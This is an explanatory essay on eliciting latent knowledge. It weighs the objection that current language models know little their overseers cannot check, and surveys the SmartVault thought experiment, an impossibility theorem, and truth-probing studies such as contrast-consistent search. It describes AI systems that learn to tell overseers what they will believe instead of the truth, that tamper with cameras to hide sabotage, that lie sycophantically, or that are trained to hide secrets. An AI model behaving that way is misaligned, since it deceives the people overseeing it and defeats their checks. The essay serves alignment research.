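# The objection that current language models know nothing humans cannot check

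## The problem of eliciting latent knowledge and the objection to testing it now

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI model to report what it knows when its overseers cannot tell whether the report is true. Overseers are the people or weaker models that judge the AI model's answers and supply the labels or rewards it learns from. Latent knowledge is information that a model represents and uses but may not report.

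Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) gave the problem its standard example in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Paul Christiano's research organisation. They thought this problem, known as ELK, was central to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. If a model makes important decisions but does not disclose basic facts it understands about their consequences, its overseers are in a bad position.

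That report was theoretical. Other researchers have since run experiments, many of them on language models. A standing objection to these experiments is that today's language models rarely know anything their overseers could not check, so an experiment on such a model leaves out what makes ELK hard.

### A diamond, a camera and a reporter

The example is an imaginary building called the SmartVault that uses sensors and actuators to protect a diamond from thieves. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the actuators well enough to stop a skilled robber, so an AI system operates them instead. The core of the system is a predictor, which takes the camera feed so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera would show if the system carried out those actions. People judge some predicted videos as good or bad, another model learns to predict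 their judgments, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video that model rates as good.

Nothing in that loop checks the diamond itself. Actions that swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera can get the same rating as actions that stop the robber, because the video looks the same. More cameras would help for a while, and Christiano and colleagues thought adding them was sensible, but they did not want to rely on them because a sophisticated enough plan might get around those too.

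Yet the predictor's computation in some sense captures the difference. To forecast correctly what the camera will show after elaborate sabotage, the predictor has to represent the sabotage somewhere in that computation. The owner would like to ask it whether the diamond is still in the room. In the comments under the Alignment Research Center's announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, Ajeya Cotra explained that the method of the theft may be beyond human understanding, as long as the outcome is not.

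To find out what the model knows, the owner needs a reporter, a part of the system that learns to answer questions about that knowledge in ordinary language. The reporter shares the predictor's internal computation. The obvious way to train it is to have people label scenes so simple that they are sure what happened, then fit the reporter to those labels. In the SmartVault, a weak AI could operate the actuators for these scenes, so that any tampering would be easy to see. The hope is that a reporter that answers correctly about simple scenes will also answer correctly about scenes that nobody can follow.

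Two very different reporters would get a perfect score in this training. The direct translator reports what the predictor itself represents as true. It finds whatever in the predictor's model of the world corresponds to "the diamond is in the room", reads off the value and puts it into words. The human simulator works out what a human overseer would conclude from the evidence the human sees, which is the actions and the predicted video, and gives that as its answer.

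People's conclusions about the training scenes are right, so the two reporters give identical answers and nothing in the data favors one over the other. Their answers differ when there is sabotage that people cannot detect. The direct translator then answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe. Mistakes in the labels favor the human simulator, because it reproduces them and so fits the labels better than an honest reporter does.

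The same thing can happen to a language model. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes a hypothetical case in which the trainers' list of answers contains no errors. Even then, training gives the model no reason to prefer telling the truth to telling questioners what they already believe.

Ontology mismatch is the main reason to doubt that training would produce the direct translator, even though that translator only has to look things up. A mismatch occurs when a model represents the world in concepts that do not match human ones. If the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, the translator can simply check each location for a diamond. If the predictor's concepts are stranger, translating them may be more complex than imitating a person. Christiano and colleagues worried most about messy mismatches, in which people might not recognise the model's concepts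 as abstractions. Much of their report consists of training schemes meant to favour the direct translator, each followed by a case in which the scheme fails.

### The argument against experiments now

Written out as an argument, the objection runs as follows.

1. ELK's special difficulty appears only where a model knows something that its overseers cannot check.
2. Current language models are rarely in that position.
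3. Gaps that experimenters manufacture differ from the real one in ways that matter.
4. So researchers can learn little about ELK from experiments on current models.

This is a reconstruction. The people quoted below each hold some part of it, and several of them would reject the conclusion.

The first premise follows almost directly from the SmartVault example. When the overseer can work out the right answer, the human simulator gives that answer too, so an overseer who has trained one by accident loses nothing. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) restated the problem in the mathematics of causal diagrams and made explicit that it depends on what humans cannot observe. They pointed out that the 2021 report never specified whose ignorance made the knowledge "latent", and that all the issues it raised occur where the fact is hidden from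 the human developers. Developers cannot make a reward depend directly on something they do not observe. Whether humans can check an answer also depends on their expertise and time (a specialist with a week may settle a question that defeats a rater with a minute), but the premise only requires that there be a line somewhere between what they can check and what they cannot.

Ontology mismatch does not obviously require a model that knows more than people do. Christiano and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they could recognise some of the computations inside a large language model but not many others, and they thought it possible that such models already did part of their thinking in alien ways. If so, part of the ELK problem exists even in models with no special knowledge, and an experimenter can study it while knowing the correct answers. Such experiments would still lack the part that makes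 ELK dangerous, which is a false report that nobody can catch.

The premise is about current models, so it could be true now and false later. It concerns a knowledge gap, which is a set of questions whose answers the model knows and its overseer can neither give nor check. Christiano and colleagues counted a wrong answer against a training method only if the model understood the question, the answer was unambiguously wrong, and the model knew that it was wrong. A language model that gets a fact wrong out of ignorance is therefore not an instance of the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), however confidently it writes. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, an introduction from a research group that works on the problem, states it conditionally: "if we're ever in a situation where our systems know things that we don't".

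The third premise is meant to block the reply that, if the world has not yet supplied a knowledge gap, experimenters could create one and keep the correct answers for grading. For instance, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained a language model to write replies that fit a female user while denying, when asked directly, that it knew the user's gender. An auditor who must guess the secret is then in roughly the overseer's position, and the experimenters can grade the guess. But a technique that extracts a planted secret may not extract knowledge that nobody planted. This premise is the hardest to assess, because almost any difference between the laboratory and the real case could count as one of the "ways that matter".

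### Who has held it

Christiano and colleagues gave the earliest version of the objection when they argued for studying the worst case in theory. They feared that a method which works on human-level AI might break down soon afterwards, and warned that it may be hard to study such breakdowns, or even to get clear warning of them, until the risk is very close. They also wrote that theory can tackle problems which are hard to test "because models are too weak". They added that the time between when experiments become straightforward and when people urgently need the answers may be short, and that a researcher who waits for better models could use up most of it.

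The worry also appears in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post called experiments on AI systems one of the best ways to find out how hard alignment will be, but it also raised technical challenges that could make it very difficult to learn about alignment by experiment and iteration alone. It offered ELK as a way to get a sense of those challenges. The author admitted to owing readers a better discussion of why.

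Collin Burns, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, made the most specific version of the objection in December 2022. He wrote that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was at most human-level, so human feedback was more or less enough to align it. He expected this to stop being true of much stronger successors. He also guessed that language models of the time might have only one internal feature for truth, corresponding very roughly to what a human would say is true, while a superhuman model might have a second for what the model itself takes to be true.

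If that guess was right, testing faced a worse problem than a shortage of hard questions. A GPT-3-class model would have had no separate belief for a direct translator to translate, and a method that seemed to find "the truth" inside the model would have found the human view of it. Burns thought research on recovering superhuman knowledge had few good evaluation setups. He kept experimenting because he reasoned that a method that uses no human labels need not depend on whether humans can answer the question.

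Evidence from the next year did little to weaken the premise. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023) described ways a model that learns from people could surpass them. It might find structure in human records that people had missed, such as cycles in a long run of astronomical observations. It might also absorb tacit knowledge, which people use in their judgments without conscious access to it. These were possible in theory, but the author found little evidence that they had happened.

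By October 2026 the claim had changed. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) still wrote that naturally occurring instances "are limited", but they meant instances of models that have relevant information and systematically withhold it. They gave this scarcity as the reason earlier researchers had relied on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show a behaviour so that others can study it. Their introduction also cites a report that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, surpasses all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Finke and colleagues evidently did not think that current models know too little to be interesting.

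Finke and colleagues' sentence sounds like Burns's, but they are making a different claim. In 2022, Burns described a shortage of knowledge in models, while Finke and colleagues describe a shortage of models that have been caught withholding knowledge. Only Burns's claim supports the objection as stated above, since a human simulator gives wrong answers because it learned to give them, not because it intends to withhold anything.

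### Useless, or merely partial

The conclusion that researchers can learn "little" has a strong and a weak reading. The strong reading is that experiments on current models are useless for ELK and researchers should do theory or wait. The weak reading is that such experiments test only part of the problem. The three premises, if true, establish only the weak one. To establish the strong one, a critic must also show that nothing learned about the testable part carries over to the rest, and none of the authors above argues for that.

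Christiano, who led the work on ELK, rejects this objection. In his post *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, he asks whether a model trained to answer honestly where humans can check will also answer honestly where they cannot, and says that "we could learn a lot about this question by running experiments today". His example uses a language model that understands French and overseers who do not. The experimenter trains the model to answer some kinds of question about a French text, then tests whether it stays honest on another kind, such as whether the speaker sounds angry.

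A long exchange under *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* discussed what the result would show. One commenter put the chance of a negative result above 80%, and argued that it would count against the hope that honesty spreads by itself from easy questions to hard ones, but not against the hope that AI assistance can help people to check more, an approach known as scalable oversight. Christiano agreed. An experiment that can separate those two hopes has some use, whatever the model's level. The commenter also expected translation from French to be an easier case than asking what a pattern of activity inside a neural network means, because people have no intuitions about the grammar of such patterns. That supports the weak form of the objection, since success on the easier problem would not show that the harder one can be solved, although failure would be a bad sign for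 it.

*Structural proxies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, generalises this. It recommends looking for problems that arise naturally in current AI from the same dynamics that would produce the future problem. For ELK, it proposes faithfulness, meaning whether the process that generated an answer was coupled to the right internal structure, rather than whether the answer was correct. It concedes that solving ELK for GPT-3 is "pretty different" from solving it for an arbitrary superintelligence, and that it is hard to tell how representative a constructed model organism is. It advises planning for problems to scale up better than solutions.

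A more direct rebuttal is that the problem already exists. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes the latent-knowledge gap as "empirical rather than purely theoretical", citing three findings: models can estimate whether their own answers are correct, their internal states can predict whether a statement is true even when the surface text misleads, and unsupervised methods can find truth-related directions in those states. This is good evidence that models hold knowledge they do not reliably express, but it does not answer the objection, which concerns knowledge that the overseer lacks. If a model fails to state the capital of Australia, for example, the overseer can look it up.

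The case for experiments also has a weakness, which Burns's guess about GPT-3 illustrates. Failing to elicit the truth from a model counts against the method only if the model knew the truth. Finke and colleagues make the same point about model organisms, writing that when the model lacks a capability, failing to elicit it "tells us little" about the technique. An experimenter who wants to learn from a negative result therefore has to use a method other than the one being tested to show that the model knew the answer.

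## What it means that people cannot check an answer

"People cannot check an answer" can mean that nobody knows it, that nobody has checked it, or that nobody could check it. The objection is about answers that nobody could check. Almost certainly nobody knows the product of two random twenty-digit numbers, and nobody has checked a model's answer, but anyone with a computer could do so in a second. If "cannot check" meant only "has not checked", the objection would be false, because models answer new questions all the time.

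One person can also know an answer that nobody else can check. A woman walking alone knows whether she saw a fox, but her friends have only her word for it. An overseer who faces a real knowledge gap is in the same position as the friends.

A false answer that people could have checked can still do damage, because training uses the labels they actually give. If a rater approves the answer because she had only one minute to read it, training rewards it just as it would if no human could have found the error. But in her case, developers can pay for more time or a better rater. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is about the cases where neither would be enough.

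### Whose limits count

How many answers people cannot check depends on who "people" are. If they are paid labellers with a few minutes per answer, the objection looks wrong, since a labeller who never studied chemistry cannot check most correct answers to a graduate chemistry exam. The objection is more plausible if they are the best experts in the field, and still more plausible if they are a team with AI assistants and a year to spend.

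Christiano and colleagues strengthened the overseer step by step to see whether the problem would go away. They began with an observer who watches the SmartVault video, then gave the labelling to an operator, a trusted person who works the actuators herself and tries to fool the observer. Suppose the camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could think of, and the operator exploits number 9. The observer happens to think of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that all is well. The operator knows what happened without having to be cleverer than the observer, because she chose the action for its effect.

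Next they supposed, generously and for the sake of argument, that the operator has AI assistants that propose hypotheses, run experiments and report the results honestly. The remaining obstacle was computation. They wanted a method that needs only a little more computation than training the AI without it, but a network may need less computation to learn something than anyone would need to put that knowledge into a form people understand. Their example was a future version of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, which might take far less computation to train than a model that could explain why a particular protein folds as it does.

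Whether people could check an answer therefore always depends on the resources they have. The well-equipped team is the fairest overseer to use in judging the objection, since nobody who raises it thinks ELK is hard merely because raters are in a hurry. Using that team also makes the second premise, about current models, easiest to defend.

### Five levels of checking

For a given overseer and budget, answers fall roughly into five levels.

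1. **Checkable at a glance.** A weak AI runs the SmartVault and tampers with the camera so clumsily that anyone watching the video can see it.
2. **Checkable by an expert with time.** A short program contains a subtle flaw. A rater who skims the code misses it, and an experienced engineer finds it after an afternoon of testing.
3. **Checkable only from records the overseer lacks.** Friedl and colleagues describe an AI that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Its developers have the same reports. If they ask whether the sun was shining, a sunshine record from the same place would settle the matter, but they do not have one.
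4. **Checkable only later or by machine.** A forecast of an election resolves when officials count the votes. A proof too long for any human referee can go through Lean, a program that verifies each step of a formally written proof.
5. **No known way to check.** Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that corrupts the SmartVault's computer memory by exploiting a fact about transistors. The conditions look innocent, and the physics behind the attack is unknown to any human.

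An answer's level depends on the overseer, so the same answer can be at level 2 for one team and level 5 for another. The level can also change when somebody invents an instrument or publishes a record.

The border between levels 4 and 5 matters most for ELK. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Paul Christiano described an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with a physics argument that people cannot follow. They can approve the design and see whether the consequences are good, or refuse such designs and give up a large range of things the AI could do for them. Approving the design and seeing whether the accelerator works is a level 4 check. Waiting for consequences does not help with the corrupted memory, because the owner would look for them through the same camera system that the AI has compromised.

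Level 5 is also a problem for experimenters, because grading an answer requires some way to check it. A graded question can therefore be at level 5 for the overseer in an experiment, but not for everyone.

### Finding an answer and checking it

Finding an answer can be far harder than checking it. The prime factors of a very large number may take years of computing to find, but checking them takes one multiplication. Mathematicians may search for a proof for decades, but once someone has written it in Lean, the program can verify it mechanically.

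This limits what superhuman performance shows. A model that finds the factors does something no person could, but its overseer can multiply them, and so can reward every right answer and penalise every wrong one. A human simulator would give the right factors too, because the overseer would accept nothing else. Most evidence that a model is superhuman comes from tasks like this, since somebody has to check the answers to establish that they are better than a human's. Such a result makes it more likely that the model also knows things people cannot check, but it is not an example of such knowledge. For instance, a laboratory can measure a protein and confirm the shape a model predicted, but nobody can confirm what the model has learned about why the protein folds that way.

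Sometimes people can easily check a "yes" but not a "no". If the SmartVault reporter's answer is that someone used vulnerability 9, an engineer can test for vulnerability 9. If its answer is that nobody tampered with the camera, she has to rule out all hundred vulnerabilities and any that nobody has thought of. When a human simulator is wrong about sabotage, it gives the reassuring answer, which is the hard one to check.

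Christiano and colleagues saw some hope in the difference between finding an answer and checking it. They imagined that aliens who simulate our universe gave us the code. Working out the rules unaided might have taken civilisation tens of thousands of years, but with the code, people might match its parts to familiar objects in a few years, and the right match might be obvious once they found it. Even a very strange model would then be checkable in principle. Christiano and colleagues did not rely on this possibility, because they could not yet describe how people would recognise the right match for any model they might receive.

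### Seeing more and inferring more

A model can know something its questioner does not for two reasons, which Friedl and colleagues illustrate with a planet and a drone.

Neptune is too faint to see with the naked eye. Astronomers inferred its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and in September 1846 Johann Galle found it with a telescope, one degree from the calculated position. Galle then had an observation that other astronomers lacked. A model with access to more data than its overseer has the same advantage, and this creates an observation gap.

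The drone streams data to a human from a camera and a LiDAR sensor, which measures distances with laser light. The human receives every data point the AI receives but cannot interpret the LiDAR points, while the AI uses them to judge the size and shape of nearby objects. This is an inference gap because neither observes those sizes and shapes directly, and the AI is better at working them out. Friedl and colleagues also mention that a model might have the same picture of the world as a human and do better mathematics with it, but they leave that possibility aside.

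Giving an overseer the missing data closes an observation gap if the overseer can read the data, but it does not close an inference gap. The SmartVault has an inference gap because its owner can look at the same camera feed and list of actions as the predictor and still not know where the diamond is. An experimenter who hides a file from the overseer creates an observation gap.

### What counts as knowing

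None of this is a knowledge gap unless the model knows the answer. Christiano and colleagues had no formal definition of knowledge and did not expect to have one until someone solved ELK. They relied instead on their three conditions for counting a wrong answer against a training method, and explained what would satisfy each one.

- **The model understands the question.** It is enough that the model can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question that clarifies the terms, such as whether a diamond hidden under the floor is "still in the room".
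- **The answer is plainly wrong.** The question has to concern something concrete, and the case must not be a borderline one. Suppose an AI that attributes flu to viruses takes questions from people who attribute it to miasma, or bad air. Whether miasma was present at a party where ten guests fell ill has no clear answer, so a mistake about it would not count.
- **The model knows better.** The best sign is that it correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event while denying that the event happened.

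An appendix lists further signs of knowledge, which may not all be necessary. One is that some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the fact, and this tracking helps the model do its task better.

Someone can have access to the evidence and still not know the truth. Friedl and colleagues give the example of two football referees who must rule on offside from their linesmen's reports. The first referee's linesmen are right 99% of the time. When they are wrong and he repeats their call, he is honest but mistaken, and no method of questioning could get the truth out of him. The second referee's linesmen are always right, but he believes they took bribes and ignores them, so he does not know the truth even though he had everything he needed to know it.

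A lucky guess also fails, because nothing in the model distinguishes the right answer from the wrong ones. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measured how often something in a model does make that distinction. They put about 1,700 factual questions to three language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, small by current standards, and drew 1,000 answers to each question. Choosing a correct answer whenever the 1,000 included one would have given an average score of 44%. Their best method for choosing an answer, a probe that reads the model's internal activations, scored 24%. They suggest that guessing may explain the correct answers that the probe missed.

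Their definition of knowledge compares answers in pairs. They pair each correct answer with each plausible wrong one, score both, and calculate the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. A share of 1 is perfect knowledge of that question. One of their questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus, though BMW has an engine called the B58. Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs. When they scored answers by how likely the model Gemma 2 9B was to write them, the correct answer scored higher in three of the eight pairs, and BMW scored highest overall. When they scored answers with the probe, the correct answer scored higher in all eight.

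*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tests what models know using only what they write. It counts a model as "knowing" a fact if the model answers correctly more than half the time on each of four questions, which makes it hard to pass by luck. Two of the questions ask for the fact in reverse, such as who played their first gig at the Boardwalk club rather than where Oasis played theirs. The paper sets a lower bar for "encoding" a fact, which means storing it. Two prompts repeat the original Wikipedia passage up to the point where the fact appears, and the model has to supply the fact more than half the time on at least one of them. Step-by-step reasoning was switched off for this test so that a model could not pass by working the fact out from other facts.

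That precaution makes sense in a study of storage but not in ELK. The drone's AI infers the shapes around it rather than memorising them, and its overseer wants to hear about those inferences. An educated guess that rests on good evidence and holds up when the question is rephrased should count as knowledge, however the model arrived at it.

A fact that a model stores but never outputs is a harder case. Gekhman and colleagues found that, for 9% of questions, their probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. Calderon and colleagues tested larger models and found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% without reasoning first. A model's failure to state a fact is therefore poor evidence that it lacks the fact.

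Such a fact is latent knowledge only if the model uses it. The probe shows that the activations contain enough information to rank the answers, but not that the model relies on that information for anything. The SmartVault's predictor, by contrast, must rely on information about the sabotage to forecast the video. Both studies also took their facts from public reference sources, so an overseer with a search engine could have checked them.

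In the opposite case, a model predicts accurately without having the concept people want to ask it about. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted trajectories well, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it further on a small set of examples to output the gravitational force on a planet. If its trajectory predictions had relied on something like Newton's laws, it should have learned this task easily. Its force predictions were poor, and the law of gravity they implied was nonsensical and changed with the data the researchers used.

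This weakens the best sign that a model knows better. Christiano and colleagues inferred knowledge of an event from correct predictions of its consequences, but the orbit model predicted correctly while apparently relying on a patchwork of rules of thumb. The comparison is limited, though, because Kepler also predicted orbits accurately without Newton's law of gravity, so a good predictor of orbits may not need that law. The test also measures how a model extrapolates from a few new examples, and a model could contain a concept and still extrapolate badly. Christiano and colleagues expected real predictors to combine rules of thumb with something closer to a connected picture of the world. But a predictor that had only rules of thumb might learn that certain actions lead to a picture of a diamond without keeping track of the diamond itself, so asking it where the diamond was would be useless.

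## Why the difficulty depends on a knowledge gap

Suppose a model knows the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions. People can label 800 of them, and they label all 800 correctly. Developers train a reporter on those 800 questions and then ask it all 1,000.

The direct translator, which reports what the model takes to be true, matches all 800 labels. The human simulator, which reports what a person would conclude, also matches them all. If the developers set aside 100 of the 800 as a test, each reporter scores 100 out of 100. Their answers differ only on the 200 questions that people cannot label. If people would do no better than chance on those, the human simulator gets about 100 of them wrong and the direct translator gets none.

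Assuming that the human simulator performs at chance is generous, because a thief who fools the camera wants people to reach the wrong answer. If the diamond is gone in 180 of the 200 cases but looks safe in all 200, the human simulator is wrong 180 times.

The human simulator makes fewer errors when the gap is smaller. If people could label 950 of the 1,000 questions and guessed at the rest, it would get about 25 wrong. If they could label all 1,000, it would get none wrong, even if the developers had paid for only 800 labels, and the choice of reporter would make no difference. Without a knowledge gap, then, ELK loses its special difficulty, which is the first premise of the objection.

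### When some of the labels are wrong

Now suppose that 2% of the 800 labels, or 16, are wrong.

| | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Labels matched, if all 800 are right | 800 | 800 |
| Labels matched, if 16 are wrong | 784 | 800 |
| Wrong answers on the 800, if 16 labels are wrong | 0 | 16 |
| Wrong answers on the other 200 | 0 | about 100 |

The human simulator now matches 16 more labels than the direct translator, all on questions that people can check. Training on these questions alone therefore favours the wrong reporter, the human simulator.

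The human simulator scores 800 only if it can predict all 16 errors. It can predict the errors of labellers who always misread double negatives, but not those of a tired labeller who sometimes clicks the wrong button. If all 16 errors were slips of the second kind, the simulator's best guess on each question would be the right answer, and both reporters would match 784 labels. If 10 were predictable and 6 were slips, the simulator would match 794.

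Friedl and colleagues make the same distinction in their causal diagrams. They call a mistake learnable if the AI's best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. They prove that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every AI that performs optimally in that training is an "evaluation simulator", their name for a human simulator whose evaluator need not be a person. Random noise need not have this effect. Real networks are not optimal and might never learn a special rule for 16 examples when a simpler rule fits the other 784. But training still pushes them toward simulating the evaluator, and the pressure grows with the number of predictable errors.

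None of this requires a knowledge gap. The developers could hire a second labeller to find the 16 errors and then correct them, but that would not work for the other 200 questions.

### What the impossibility theorem proves

Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy that gives feedback only on an AI's behaviour is certain to produce an honest AI, even if all the feedback is correct. Their theorem has three main conditions.

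- The evaluator rewards an answer when it matches the evaluator's own best guess.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes in the training situations but would make one in some situation outside them.
- The training strategy is indifferent between all AIs that perform optimally in the training situations, so it may produce any of them.

For simplicity, they also assume that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, which sets aside ontology mismatch. They assume that each question asks for the value of one variable and that the AI is never mistaken about what it directly observes. An answer counts as honest if it gives the value the AI considers most probable.

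The proof compares two goals an AI might acquire, giving the answer most likely to be true and giving the answer the evaluator will agree with. As long as the evaluator is always right, both goals require the same answers, so training cannot distinguish them. Once the evaluator makes a mistake, they require different answers. An AI with the second goal can therefore pass training perfectly and give dishonest answers afterwards. For example, an engineer might label code snippets as correct or faulty without ever making an error, and the AI she trains could still learn to predict her verdict rather than whether the code is correct. The difference would show only on code with faults too subtle for her to notice, so she would not discover it.

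The knowledge gap matters because of the second condition. If the evaluator were right in every possible situation, the two goals would never require different answers. In one of Friedl and colleagues' football examples, an infallible video review checks every call after the match, so the referee's best policy is to report what he believes. But the condition requires only that the evaluator make a mistake, and an evaluator in a hurry makes mistakes too. The theorem therefore applies to careless evaluation as well as to questions that nobody could check.

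"Impossibility" is a strong word for this result, because the theorem shows only that training may produce the evaluation simulator, not how likely that is. The theorem follows from the more general lemma that if two goals fit the training situations equally well, a strategy that is indifferent between them may produce an AI with either one. By similar reasoning, nobody can be certain that a network trained on photographs of dogs in daylight will recognise a dog at night. People often rely on such networks anyway because they can test them at night, but they cannot run the equivalent test when there is a knowledge gap.

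There are at least two ways to avoid the theorem's conclusion. The first is to drop the assumption of indifference, since real training favours some solutions over others. Christiano and colleagues tried to exploit this with their training schemes. The second is to base feedback on more than the model's behaviour. A developer who could read a model's beliefs from its activations could reward it for reporting them, but this would require knowing which activation patterns are its beliefs. Friedl and colleagues leave such feedback to future work.

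### Looking for the model's own belief

The main reply to the first premise is that finding that pattern is already hard on questions anyone can answer. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known early attempt, contrast-consistent search (CCS), which was designed to work without labels so that human labeling errors could not affect it.

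The method starts by turning each question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The language model reads both, and the researchers record its internal activations. They subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" statement and the average "No" activation from every "No" statement, so that the last word alone does not give the statements away. Then they train a probe to turn each activation into a probability that the statement is true. Call the two probabilities p⁺ (for "Yes") and p⁻ (for "No"). The probe never sees a correct answer. For each question, training tries to make this quantity small:

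[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term penalises a probe that gives both statements a probability of 0.5. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.1, the loss is 0.01. If both are 0.5, it is 0.25, and if both are 0.9, it is 1.45.

A probe that gives 0.1 to "cats are mammals" and 0.9 to its negation also has a loss of 0.01. Minimizing the loss can at best sort statements into two groups, without showing which group is true. In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues treated as true whichever group gave the higher accuracy, and they described in an appendix how one might choose the group without labels.

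They tested six models on ten sets of questions about topics such as film reviews, news and common sense. They left one model out of the averages because its training had included most of the test material. For the other five, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for asking the model directly and correcting for any bias towards one answer. A probe trained with the correct labels reached 83.7%, so CCS missed some of the information that a probe could find. The accuracy of CCS varied about half as much across different prompts as that of direct questioning.

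Burns and colleagues got their most interesting result for ELK by putting a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one, expecting the model to continue the pattern. Most of the models did not, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9% when it was asked directly. The accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The CCS probe had apparently found something that stayed accurate while the model's answers got worse.

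### Bananas, sheds and Alice

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) showed that what a probe finds need not be knowledge. Its first argument starts with any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters. Suppose the probe outputs p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the question has the property, and the reverse when it does not. Both terms of the loss are then zero, so a probe can score perfectly by tracking any such property.

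This proves that such probes exist but not that training finds them, so the researchers tested this experimentally. They took film reviews that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, could classify as positive or negative, and added the word "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. The CCS probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance, and many of the probes instead separated banana prompts from shed prompts perfectly. Two simpler methods that pick out the most prominent pattern in the activations gave similar results.

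Real datasets don't have the words "banana" and "shed" inserted at random, so the next experiment used an opinion instead. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, and stated whether she thought each review was positive. The probes learned to predict Alice's stated view rather than whether the review was positive. In a subtler version, Alice answered example questions correctly except when they were about companies, because she disliked capitalism. She gave no opinion on the final question. When that question was about a company, almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, gave the answer Alice would have given instead of the correct one. The simpler methods mostly gave the correct answer here.

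Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that, in the experiment with stated opinions, the probe may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt. That would require no representation of her beliefs. But they expect methods that come after CCS to have the same problem. A language model that predicts text from the internet benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Each of these sets of beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own, so adding more tests of consistency may not identify the model's. Burns had hoped there would be few enough truth-like features to check one by one, but Farquhar and colleagues think there would be many.

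A human overseer's beliefs would be another such set. A probe that finds Alice's opinion fails in the same way as the human simulator, but on questions whose answers the experimenters already know.

Probes trained with correct labels did well in all of these experiments, so the information was in the activations and the unsupervised methods missed it. This helps little with ELK, which concerns questions for which humans can't supply correct labels.

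### What later truth probes have found

Both of those papers studied models that are now several generations old. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) pointed out that CCS assumes knowledge is the most prominent difference left once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual test datasets make unsupervised methods such as CCS look better than they are. These datasets often have no feature more prominent than truth, contain equal numbers of true and false examples, and include only questions to which the model can give a definite answer. The researchers built datasets that each lacked one of these properties. No method they tried did reliably well on any of the three challenges, including methods that train on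 easy questions to get good answers to hard ones. Combining methods helped only partly.

Other researchers have asked whether a model has a single "truth direction", a pattern in its activations that separates true statements from false ones on any subject. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on simple sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", using models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In some early layers, a probe that was nearly perfect on these sentences misclassified almost every sentence containing "not". In the middle layers, it handled both kinds. The directions were reliable mainly when the model only had to recall a fact, and much less reliable when it had to keep track of intermediate results, such as when counting how many cities on a list are in Germany.

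This weakness matters for ELK because knowledge that a model has and people cannot check is more likely to come from many steps of inference than to be a simple fact about Paris. If probes trained on easy facts already fail on counting cities, we should not expect them to work on questions that a team of experts cannot answer. However, the models in this test were small, and a larger one may represent the results of inference more cleanly.

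In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) give a more hopeful account, based mainly on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They built sets of statements that were true or false by definition, by observation, by logic, in fiction or in ethics. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others but failed almost entirely on sycophantic lying, where the model changes an answer to fit the user's stated belief. They scored about 0.55 there, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

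When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the kinds of truth and lying together, it did well on all of them. They conclude that general truth directions exist alongside narrow ones, and that training on one kind of example often fails to find the general one. This partly reconciles their results with 2025 studies that found the directions for different tasks to be nearly at right angles. But this training requires correctly labelled examples of the kind of lie one wants to catch, which an overseer facing a knowledge gap does not have. When Ying and colleagues pushed the model's activations along the general direction, its preference for correct answers became slightly weaker, while pushing along most of the narrow directions strengthened it. A probe can apparently find a pattern that tracks truth without the model using that pattern to decide what to say.

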